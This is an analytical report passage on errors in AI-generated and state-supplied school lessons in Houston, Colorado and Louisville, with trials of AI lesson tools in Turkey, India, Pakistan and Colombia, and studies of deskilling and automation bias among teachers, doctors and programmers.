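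KHOU 11 confirmed that ChatGPT had written the essay portion of at least one Demonstration of Learning. Sim Kern, a former teacher with two children in the district, pointed to an odd heading and closing sentences unrelated to the paragraph, and concluded that whoever wrote the prompt had not read the output. Scores on these quizzes determined which children got more help from the teacher, so a confusing quiz could have sent a child to the wrong room.

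It is less clear whether teachers were free to correct the lessons. After KHOU 11's first story, the district said that teachers "can and should" make the lessons work for their own classes. The teachers who had contacted the station said they were terrified of losing their jobs for speaking up. Both statements can be true, since a right to adapt lessons is of little use to teachers who expect trouble for using it. Teachers who are afraid to complain are also unlikely to report errors.

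Houston could correct its lessons much faster than the state could. *Adjustments made to HISD curriculum mid-school year* (Nguyen, 2023) reports that the district collected materials from teachers on Friday 20 October 2023 and told them to expect new plans on Monday. Jackie Anderson, the union's president, called the switch chaotic. A teacher who gets plans on Monday morning for that day's class has no evening to check them for faults. However, an elementary teacher who spoke anonymously to Nguyen welcomed the change. She expected the new plans to be less rigid, and she liked that working teachers helped vet them.

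The district also rewrote courses, such as Eureka Math and Amplify Reading, after the state had approved them. The state also does not review everything that districts add. Lehrer-Small reported in the Houston Landing, a local news site, that dozens of Houston classes had watched a climate video from the conservative media group PragerU, which neither the agency nor the board had approved. The state had no objection, because districts have wide discretion over what they teach.

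Complaints continued about two years after the takeover. Caroline Ship, a retired English teacher with 38 years of experience, told the Houston Defender that many of the English lessons were "riddled with errors" and that teachers spent time correcting them before class. Miles denied this but said he had corrected errors and was still improving the lessons. Neither gave a count of the errors. According to Government Technology, the schools in the system have shown stronger academic growth than the district's other schools, though they also get more money per pupil.

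In June 2026, about six weeks before the school year began, Houston replaced part of this curriculum with Bluebonnet. In September the radio station KTRH broadcast an item about AI-made errors in Houston classwork. *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026) describes a map with misspelled or invented places, a story in which characters' names change, and a picture of animals that don't look right. Parents found the errors at home, after the work had passed through the school. The headline refers to "parents", but the summary mentions only one parent. KTRH was summarising another report, which it did not name. It gave no school, grade or number of worksheets, and did not say whether the material came from Bluebonnet, the district's own writers or a single teacher. The item is therefore weak evidence about mandated lessons in particular, though errors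 of this kind are typical of AI-generated text and pictures.

### A Colorado district drops Bluebonnet

Montezuma-Cortez, a district of 2,200 pupils in southwestern Colorado, copied Houston's system in May 2026 and soon adopted Bluebonnet, as Houston had. The school board voted 4–3 against the course on 11 August, according to Chalkbeat, an education news site. The district's elementary schools stopped using it the next day, the third day of school.

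Laura DeWitt, the board's vice president, had looked through some of the materials on the first day. In a story about a Japanese man who came to Houston to plant rice in 1904, she found a map that put Houston beside the Florida panhandle. She called such mistakes "robot errors", meaning that AI had probably made them. Chalkbeat reported no evidence of how the map was made, and a person could easily have misplaced a label. If the schools had the corrected edition, the error had also remained after the review that produced the 4,200 changes.

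The board voted one day after the map was noticed, and the course was out of classrooms a day later. DeWitt could act so fast because she sat on the board, while a teacher who noticed the same map would have had to send feedback to an agency in another state. But the board could move that quickly only by dropping the whole course, which probably left teachers scrambling for replacement lessons in the first week of term. Besides the map, members objected to the many lessons about Texas, the lack of public review and the failure to check the course against Colorado's standards.

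Bluebonnet entered the district through an agreement with Houston. The version the board approved in May did not mention the course, but the version Superintendent Eddie Ramirez signed in June did. Ramirez told the board that he had not noticed the change and had signed because he thought the district's lawyer had vetted the document. Some members doubted this explanation. If it is true, he was in the same position as a teacher who trusts a lesson because its publisher has signed an affidavit.

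### An error-filled booklet that nobody had to use

Compulsion cannot explain every failure to catch errors. In August 2026, Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, sent its pupils home with a bound agenda (a school diary) whose reference pages AI had plainly generated. *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use* (Novak, 2026) lists some of the errors. The map of the United States labeled Kentucky "Venecky" and Illinois "Vitoiis", the periodic table was nonsense, and there was an extra planet called Marc.

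No script was involved, and anyone at the school who had looked at the map for a few seconds would have seen that their own state's name was wrong. Most likely nobody looked, perhaps because a map in a diary seems too dull to check. The Houston teachers who complained had a strong reason to read their material, because they had to teach it the next day. Staff have no such reason to read a booklet that pupils carry home, and many AI-drafted documents are like the booklet in this respect.

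### Errors nobody reported

All of these cases became public because someone noticed a fault and complained. The figure of 4,200 corrections therefore measures how many changes the agency decided to make, not how many errors teachers read out without noticing. The denominator in the earlier error model, the total number of errors, is unknown, so no one can work out the share that teachers caught.

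Texas could have estimated how many errors went unnoticed. If teachers and editors search the same books separately, the overlap between their lists indicates how many errors both missed. Suppose teachers report 200 errors, editors find 300, and 60 are on both lists. The teachers have then found a fifth of the editors' errors. If they found the same share of all errors, the total is about 1,000, and the two groups together have found only 440. The true total would probably be higher, since errors that are hard for one group to see are usually hard for the other. But the published accounts don't separate the teachers' finds from the officials', so they can't be used to make this estimate. Experimenters can get a more direct answer by planting known errors in the material.

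The number of edits also depends on how much scrutiny a book gets. Bluebonnet's religious content attracted journalists, records requests and hostile board members, and few mathematics workbooks get that much attention. The four publishers with 16 edits in total may have produced books with fewer errors, or fewer people may have read them closely.

No one checked a comparison group of teachers who wrote their own lessons. A wrong answer on a teacher's own worksheet reaches one class, and no board votes on the worksheet. To find out whether supplied lessons contain more mistakes than ordinary ones, someone would have to collect a few hundred teachers' own worksheets and check them as closely as Texas has checked Bluebonnet. The teachers' worksheets might well contain more mistakes.

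## Studies of teachers using AI-made lessons

Many teachers now get worksheets and lesson plans from a chatbot. In a 2026 Learning First survey of almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales, three-quarters used AI to develop teaching resources, according to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, an essay by a former Spanish teacher. Unlike the teachers in Houston, teachers who use AI can usually change or discard any draft. If teachers leave supplied lessons uncorrected only because they lack the discretion to change them, we would expect them to correct AI drafts freely.

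### A trial in Turkey

The strongest evidence on how AI-made lessons affect pupils comes from a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, June 2026). In spring 2025, the University of Pennsylvania researchers gave an AI teaching assistant to some teachers at a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey, while the rest taught as usual. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in 14 schools.

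The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and drew on a database of material from the official curriculum. It had ready-made settings for tasks such as planning lessons, writing exams and dealing with misconceptions. Teachers got an hour's training and used the assistant for ten weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 85 whole subject departments to three groups, because colleagues in a department often share materials. One group got the tool, another got the tool and weekly emails about how much they were using it, and the third got nothing.

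Pupils whose teachers had the tool rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation, the wish to learn something for its own sake, was 0.11 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average exam scores did not change. The schools used standardised exams administered by outsiders, so teachers could not have affected the scores by marking differently.

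The tool's effects differed between weaker and stronger teachers, which the averages don't show. The researchers classed teachers as weaker if their classes had been doing worse before the trial than those of colleagues in the same department. Kirschner, an educational psychologist, reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that the pupils of weaker teachers with the tool scored 0.129 standard deviations lower in the exams and were 0.183 standard deviations less confident. Pupils of stronger teachers were not reliably harmed and may have gained slightly.

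In two-thirds of their conversations with the tool, the teachers asked for finished materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Only 16 per cent of conversations dealt with misconceptions, feedback or adapting work to different pupils. The median conversation had two prompts, so a typical teacher made a request and perhaps asked for one change. Sungu said in Barshay's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026) that teachers might be using AI "as a crutch".

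Teachers in the trial's comparison group could use other AI tools. Sungu thinks this may have made the harm look smaller than it is, but the custom tool may also have been worse than the chatbots those teachers chose. The researchers did not measure motivation or confidence at the start, so they relied on random assignment to make the groups alike. Exam scores were bunched near the top of the scale, which makes small changes hard to see in classes that were already doing well and may explain part of the gap between weaker and stronger teachers.

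Published accounts also differ on the trial's size. Edutopia's *Using AI for Lesson Planning* reports more than 500 teachers, 24 schools and about 14,000 pupils. The 14,000 is probably the number of pupil-course records, since 2,816 pupils taking five courses each would produce about that many. If the other two figures count all the teachers and schools the researchers originally assigned, most of the teachers dropped out before the analysis, and the results are less reliable.

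Most importantly, nobody watched the lessons or read the materials, so the trial can't separate the possible explanations. According to Pedro's *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* (2026), the researchers suggest that pupils missed the teacher's own voice, with its jokes and favourite examples, or that teachers thought less about lessons they had not planned. The worksheets may also have been worse than the old ones.

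### Weaker teachers in Virginia and Turkey

Jackson and Makarin found almost the reverse in Virginia, where supplied lessons with some support raised scores in weaker teachers' classes by about 0.11 standard deviations. Why would supplied lessons help weaker teachers in one place and harm them in the other?

Kirschner argues that teachers work out what their pupils will misunderstand while planning, so a teacher who hands over the planning loses that understanding. He makes the same complaint about teacher-proof textbooks. However, teachers in Virginia and at Bridge in Kenya also used lessons that other people had planned, and their pupils gained. The loss of planning may well harm teachers over the years, but it can't by itself explain a fall in scores within ten weeks, so what replaces the teacher's own plan must also matter.

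A company's editors had checked the lessons in Virginia, and every teacher got the same ones. In Turkey, the AI drew on a database of official material, but it wrote a new lesson for each request, and the teacher who asked was the first to read it. In terms of the earlier error model, the publisher's share of the checking was close to zero, so catching errors depended almost entirely on *p*, the teacher's chance of noticing a fault. A low *p* hurts a weak teacher much more when nobody else has already removed most of the errors.

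A weak teacher's pupils could still gain from AI drafts if her own lessons were worse than the drafts. In the Turkish schools, though, departments shared materials, so a weaker teacher who turned to AI may have given up good worksheets written by a stronger colleague. The researchers did not test this, but it would explain why the harm fell on weaker teachers' pupils.

Support is another possible difference. However, reminders seem to have been the most useful part of the support in Virginia, and one of the Turkish groups also got them. Email reminders can lead teachers back to a good lesson they had forgotten, but they probably help less when a teacher has to judge whether a lesson she has just generated is good.

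Training and a more carefully designed tool might help more. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) describes an ongoing test of ShaIA, an AI lesson planner, with mathematics teachers in grades 6 to 9 at public schools in poor areas of Bogotá. ShaIA suggests ways to teach pupils of different levels in the same class, and the teachers are trained to use it. After about three months, pupils at schools with the planner scored roughly 0.2 standard deviations higher in mathematics.

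That result is preliminary and less reliable than the Turkish one. It comes from 29 of the 158 schools in the trial, and the researchers did not choose the 29 at random. Some schools assigned the planner declined it, and in a few cases a comparison school took their place, which undid the random assignment in those groups of schools. A different way of comparing the schools gives an effect of 0.4, double the first estimate, so the size of the effect is still uncertain. The final tests are due before the end of 2026. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales expected the planner to help weaker teachers in particular, so a result for those teachers would be the most useful one to compare with the Turkish findings.

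Sungu offers another explanation, that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft and weaker ones use it unchanged. The two-prompt conversations fit this, but they do not show who revised what. The tool's records would look the same whether a teacher printed a worksheet as it was or rewrote half of it in a word processor.

Feedback on pupils' work is better documented. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) covers 1,349 AI-written comments and what 117 teachers did with them. The teachers passed on about 80 per cent unchanged. Although they all had the same tool, around half never edited a comment, while about a tenth edited more than two-thirds of theirs. Passing on a good comment unchanged is sensible, but we cannot tell from the edit rate how many of the unchanged comments were wrong. When teachers edited, they often cut long explanations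 down to short corrections, which suggests that they were adapting the comments to their pupils more than looking for mistakes.

### How good the lessons are

Reviewers who judge AI-assisted lessons on paper tend to think well of them. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, ran a trial in which teachers prepared science lessons with ChatGPT. Experts who did not know how the teachers had made the materials found no significant difference in quality, according to Edtech Insiders' *How AI Is Changing Teaching Workflows*. The experts judged what teachers and ChatGPT had produced together, so the trial did not measure the quality of ChatGPT's unedited drafts.

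*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson-planning tool for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. The tool also used GPT-4o. The AI first drafted learning objectives for a topic from the state textbook, and a curator, usually an experienced teacher of the subject, corrected them. The AI then wrote a lesson plan in English from the corrected objectives, and the curator reviewed it block by block. A separate model translated the plan into Kannada, the state's main language, and a curator who taught in Kannada reviewed the translation. Other teachers could use the plan only after these reviews.

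| | English plans | Kannada plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in the analysis | 965 | 26 |
| Content blocks that curators changed | 4.1% | 94.4% |
| Share of those changes that affected only formatting | 70.7% | 2.5% |

In English, curators changed the content of about 92 of 7,744 blocks, or roughly one for every ten plans. Many of these changes corrected multiple-choice questions with wrong or repeated answers. Though few, these errors matter because pupils see the questions directly.

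The low figure depends on an earlier step, in which curators revised the AI's draft objectives. They found the drafts superficial and often rewrote them extensively. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the draft covered basic definitions but left out image formation and the types of mirror. Once the objectives were right, the plans needed little work. One curator thought that setting objectives definitely required an expert, but that an ordinary teacher could spot the two or three small things wrong with a plan. The Turkish teachers, with their two prompts, probably skipped most of the work on objectives.

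The Kannada figure comes from only 26 plans, but it is so high that the small sample hardly matters. The translations were too literal. A mathematics lesson used a word for "uniformity" instead of "symmetry", and a science lesson used a word for "spectacles" instead of "mirrors". Fluent readers notice these faults at once, unlike most factual errors, so the two edit rates reflect how visible the faults were as well as how many there were.

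Some curators also changed nothing, while one changed almost 17 per cent of the blocks. The differences between curators were nearly four times as large as those between subjects. Some of this was a matter of taste, especially in English lessons. But only one curator read each plan, so nobody knows whether the curators who made fewer changes had better plans or read less closely. Giving the same plans to two curators and comparing their changes, as Texas could have done with Bluebonnet, would have helped to answer that.

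These models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. In studies from 2024 that Dennison and colleagues cite, AI-written lessons kept to rigid formats and rarely allowed for differences between pupils. By 2025 some educational AI systems had become very accurate. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial at five British secondary schools in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a model that drafted messages to pupils. Of the 3,617 messages, five contained a factual error. These were short replies, not whole lessons. A tutor who read a hundred messages a day would meet an error about once every seven working days, and it is hard to keep reading carefully when errors are that rare.

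Factual accuracy is only part of what makes a lesson good. In September 2026, EdReports, which reviews American school materials, looked at the AI features of ten providers. Its *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* concludes that the field has made more progress on judging risks such as privacy and bias than on judging the teaching. Reviewers still have no consistent way to tell whether an AI feature improves learning, or whether a course remains coherent after AI has altered it. A reviewer can check one worksheet, but the order of examples over a term, which Engelmann cared about, is lost if a teacher generates each lesson separately.

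### What teachers changed in India

Over 1,000 Karnataka teachers used the curated plans between December 2024 and March 2025. They made 5,542 copies for their own classes and edited 85 of them, or 1.5 per cent. The interviews suggest that this low editing rate, though it looks like automation bias, has another explanation.

The state requires teachers to submit lesson plans in a fixed format, and writing one used to take 45 to 90 minutes. With the tool, most teachers finished in under 15 minutes. About 61 per cent of users generated all their plans for the term in one sitting. An English teacher with 18 years' experience explained that a lesson takes 10 to 15 class periods, but the plan she submits for it is one page long. She had no reason to edit a document that was mainly for an inspector. Experienced teachers said they adapted the plans in their heads, using ideas from colleagues, training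 sessions and WhatsApp groups.

Dennison and colleagues conclude that the low edit rate does not mean that teachers accepted the plans passively. That may be right, but teachers have a reason to tell interviewers that they use their own judgment. The project relied on interviews, surveys and computer records, and did not observe lessons or test pupils. The 1.5 per cent edit rate does show that an organisation can't tell from its software whether people are checking, because the record looks the same for a teacher who rethinks every lesson without editing the file and for one who reads it out as written.

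Some officials still insisted on handwritten plans because they believed that writing a plan out makes a teacher engage with it. Teachers now copied the AI's plan by hand, which does no more to ensure attention than the logs kept by Bainbridge's operators, who could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

Many teachers wanted to share activities that had worked in class, but they could edit only their own copies. Their improvements stayed private, like the secret repairs to scripts.

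### Checking against the textbook

The Karnataka teachers could rely on curators, but most teachers who use a general chatbot have to find their own way to check what it writes. In Pakistan, they mainly used the textbook. Farooq and colleagues interviewed their 13 teachers between March and October 2026. The teachers gave the AI a task when something outside it, such as a textbook or marking scheme, defined a correct answer and they felt able to apply that standard.

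Nine of the 13 accepted AI drafts or more substantial help with lesson plans, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives. They let the AI produce activities and questions but decided themselves what pupils should learn. The curators in Karnataka divided the work in a similar way.

A computer science teacher asked AI for a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests but checked every question. Another teacher tried twice to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI's help, and both lessons failed. The teacher succeeded only after going back to the textbook, and now reads the textbook first and turns to AI once the topic makes sense. This is a good practice because the reading allows a person to judge what AI drafts.

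Checking AI-assisted answers against the textbook shows where the two disagree, but not which is wrong. When an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed textbook at one college, the vice-principal stopped teachers from using ChatGPT. Pupils in Punjab sit exams based on the textbook, so this makes practical sense even if the AI was right. But the check would not have helped a teacher with a faulty copy of Bluebonnet, where the official text itself was wrong.

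Checking also takes time, and some schools gave teachers far more time than others. A mathematics teacher at a government school had classes of 50 to 70 pupils and lost about a month of lessons to duties such as polio campaigns and elections. The teacher expected that colleagues facing such a backlog would stop thinking about whether AI did good or harm. Private schools offered more help, including planning software and training. One teacher's school also gave a monthly award for using AI in lesson plans, which doesn't encourage teachers to reject AI's output.

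All of this is based on what teachers said they did; Farooq and colleagues did not watch them check anything. The interviews may help explain why the Turkish pupils lost motivation. Several government teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes, even though an answer key made the marking easy to check, because pupils expected to see the teacher's own effort. The one pupil in the study accepted AI wording if it reflected the teacher's judgment, but rejected feedback the teacher had pasted in without reading. One pupil is weak evidence, but if others feel the same, an error-free lesson can still demotivate a class.

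### Experts, novices and repair

Skilled teachers do a lot of work on AI drafts. Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson, in *When the prompting stops*, interviewed 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia, who described reviewing, repairing and sometimes completely redoing what the AI had written. One Australian teacher could not get it to produce material that fitted Victoria's legal system, according to EducationHQ's *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material*. Asking again often made the text blander. The AI had no information about a teacher's pupils or school, so better prompts helped only to a limited extent.

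Sungu has the same trouble in his university teaching. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* quotes him as saying that the first output "just looks great", but that the examples and numbers don't make sense unless he immerses himself in them. He spends as much time improving the material as AI would have saved him.

In *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, Mishra infers from the Swedish and Australian interviews that novices are at risk because they can't see the flaws in a lesson and so can't fix them. This is plausible and agrees with Grossman and Thompson's warning about new teachers using materials uncritically. But the interviews can't confirm it, because everyone interviewed had used AI tools and felt confident using them at work, so there was no group of beginners to compare.

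Dennison and colleagues come nearer to a comparison. They report that newer teachers followed the written plans more closely, while experienced ones relied on plans in their heads. However, the teachers they interviewed had between 7 and 27 years of experience, so none were beginners. In Turkey, the researchers identified weaker teachers by their pupils' results, not by years in the job, so that group could include veterans and leave out strong new teachers.

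Whether a teacher can correct an AI's mistake also depends on what the mistake is about. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) follows seven middle-school mathematics teachers who used GPT-4o to rewrite problems from a published course around their pupils' interests. Aniefuna reports in *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* that the AI once proposed the video game for such a lesson, although Minecraft's world is made of square blocks. A teacher who has never seen the game may miss the problem, however well she knows geometry. The teachers also asked ChatGPT which streamers and snacks were popular, though they could not check the answers themselves. Their pupils could judge the references, and found some too general to care about.

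These teachers started from problems whose mathematics a publisher had already tested, though a bad AI suggestion could still spoil a problem's setting. This is safer than asking AI for a whole lesson, as long as the teacher compares the new version with the original.

Mishra adds that the experts' repairs hide the faults in the AI's drafts. A head teacher who visits the classes of her best staff sees good lessons made with AI and may conclude that the tool is ready for everyone. If the school then gives the tool to its newest teachers, it will be judging the drafts by lessons that experts had already fixed. *Fixing teachers' problems?* (Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn, 2026) also describes this repair work as often hidden.

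## Experiments on skill and error-catching among people who use AI

Interviews with teachers who repair AI drafts can't show whether those teachers are slowly losing the skill they need to do it. Skill loss is easier to study in medicine and programming. A clinic can count how often doctors find growths in the bowel with AI help, then switch off the AI and count again. Several teams have done this, while others have given programmers or paid volunteers an AI assistant for a few minutes and then taken it away.

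### Doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI detectors mark anything in the video that looks like a growth. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who had become used to the detector performed without it.

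Four Polish centres introduced an AI detector for colonoscopies at the end of 2021, in a trial that switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the detector arrived (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

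Veterans who lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months are deskilling much faster than Apple or Bainbridge would have expected. Healthcare in Europe (2025) quoted a comment that called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence in medicine.

The main objection is that the patients changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from the waiting list. The centres' caseload, including examinations with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, so they couldn't tell whether the doctors were rushing.

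The rate on days with the detector is a further reason for doubt, because at 25.3 per cent it was also lower than the 28.4 per cent the doctors had managed before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that unaided doctors got worse, and that this may have made the detector look better than it was in earlier trials. But the rates with and without the detector would also both have fallen if the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find. The centres with the highest rates at the start fell furthest, as would be expected if chance had raised their rates in the first period. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

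If the fall was real, a change of habit seems a more likely cause than lost skill. The doctors still practised without AI on some days, so they had little chance to forget how to search a bowel, but they may have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that doctors who rely on the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Such a habit might disappear soon after the detector is removed, sooner than a forgotten skill would return.

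Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics who did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI polyp detector, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

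| Share of examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The detector helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse after using the detector than before. Three of the experienced doctors found fewer polyps than at the start and three found more.

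A trial with 13 doctors could miss a small loss, but probably not one as large as the Polish result. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI arrived were 0.69 times the odds before. In Norway, the corresponding figure for experienced doctors was 0.93, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. However, the two studies measured different outcomes, and the Norwegian doctors judged polyp size themselves.

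The Norwegian result is less reassuring about the beginners. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The seven were also about 17 months further into the study, and doctors at that stage might well improve with practice alone. The trial had no group of trainees who never used the detector, so nobody knows how good these seven would have become without it.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a three-year study at one centre, which put detectors in half its examination rooms. Pedersen and colleagues report that unaided detection did not decline, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. This counts against the idea that regular exposure to a detector is enough to reduce a doctor's skill, although over three years doctors may also have improved for other reasons. The case for deskilling among experienced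 people is therefore about as weak in medicine as it was in schools.

### Learning with an assistant at hand

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software engineers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers were mostly junior and used Python every week but didn't know Trio. They had 35 minutes to write two features with it. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the other wrote all the code themselves. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

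The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, an effect size of 0.74. That gap of 17 percentage points means the AI group scored about a quarter lower, though papers that cite the result, such as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), tend to call it a 17 per cent reduction. The AI group finished around two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, according to Anthropic, the AI company that funded the work. Debugging means finding out why code fails, which a person must be able to do to check code that an AI has written.

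The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which Anthropic suspects is why they learned more. Similarly, Remillard's mathematics teachers learned from their textbook when they had to decide what to do next. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Four engineers handed it the whole job, finished fastest and scored 39 per cent. Four others kept asking it to fix their code, took the longest and scored 24 per cent. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65 per cent. Two people scored highest, at 86 per cent, by letting the AI write the code and then questioning it about what it had written. From the outside, these two looked almost the same as the engineers who delegated everything. But the groups are tiny and the engineers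 chose their own methods, so the curious ones might have done well anyway.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke, a software engineer, objects that half of the AI group retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, and that with those people excluded, the AI users were 25 per cent faster. Goedecke also objects that the assistant, GPT-4o, was already an old model, and points out that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more in a year by finishing more tasks.

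That last objection can be checked roughly against the study's numbers. An AI user who scores 50 where others score 67 has learned about three-quarters as much, if the quiz score is a fair measure of learning. If she also needs only three-quarters of the time, she can complete a third more tasks and learn as much in total. But this assumes that four half-understood libraries are worth as much as three well-understood ones, which is doubtful for debugging. A better model than the old one used in the study would probably have left its users with even fewer errors to learn from.

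The quiz came straight after the task, so nobody knows how much either group remembered a month later. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) covers an even shorter period, with three online experiments of about 15 minutes each and 1,222 American participants. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the solutions already loaded, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers took skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

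| Experiment | People recruited | Last three problems solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues found a flaw in their first experiment. They had dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants without AI but kept those who could pass by copying from it. As a result, 97 per cent of the AI group stayed in the analysis, compared with 74 per cent of the group without AI. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap between the groups in solving problems shrank by more than half, and the gap in skipping them was small enough to be due to chance.

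Most of the harm was among people who asked the AI for answers. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly done this solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who used the AI for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had it. The few who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89 per cent, but people who make that choice are probably not typical.

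The adults who used AI can't have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour, but they had mostly skipped the practice and perhaps got used to quick answers, while the comparison group had just practised on 11 or 12 similar problems. Participants were also paid the same whatever they did, and people whose jobs depended on the result would presumably try harder. Still, the experiments resemble checking AI work in that people have to start thinking for themselves just after a machine has done the easy part.

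Some trainees have learned more with AI than without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with a detector did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained in the usual way. The study had only six doctors and used existing records instead of assigning the training at random. But the result makes sense, because a detector shows the trainee where to look and she still has to steer the camera and decide what she is seeing, whereas the Trio assistant wrote the code. A teacher with a script is like the trainee doctor while she is teaching, which may be why scripts can produce competent teaching quickly, but in planning lessons she is more like an engineer who delegated the coding to AI.

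Experienced workers can also be beginners. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using a skill a person already has from forming a new one, and applies the distinction to each person in each field. Shen and Tamkin's engineers knew Python but were beginners in Trio. By the same reasoning, a history teacher with 20 years' experience is a beginner when she has to cover a geography class, and that is when she is likely to ask an AI for a lesson. The paper adds that records of AI use at work mostly come from skilled people. A company that looks only at its own records may therefore see faster work but no sign of the learning its newer staff have missed.

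A learner can also acquire the wrong skill, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call "mis-skilling" in *AI as Teammate*. They cite an experiment in which medical students who read misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who read none, and the misled students' confidence was no longer related to whether they were right. Amy's pupils learned the wrong rule about main ideas in the same way.

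### Automation bias and planted errors

Automation bias takes two forms. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the first to people overlooking signs of an error and believing the system's judgment is better than their own. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

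Researchers measure error-catching by planting known errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes one such experiment, which Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the replies contained errors. The doctors could edit the replies before "sending" them, but Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not address the errors adequately.

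As the comparison with scripted teachers predicted, full discretion was not enough. These doctors caught only 25 to 35 per cent of the errors.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system rated videos of teaching, researchers planted wrong ratings among the correct ones, and experts said how far they agreed with each rating. The experts objected to 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of errors of four points, but only 29 per cent of errors of two points. They also caught more false positives (51 per cent) than false negatives (40 per cent), where the AI had missed something. Omissions may be particularly hard to find in medical notes too, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, because the reader has to recognise what isn't there.

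Experience helps people catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 19.8 per cent of the time, the middle group 24.8 per cent and the most experienced 45.5 per cent. Beginners did much worse, as Grossman and Thompson's warning about new teachers would suggest, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time.

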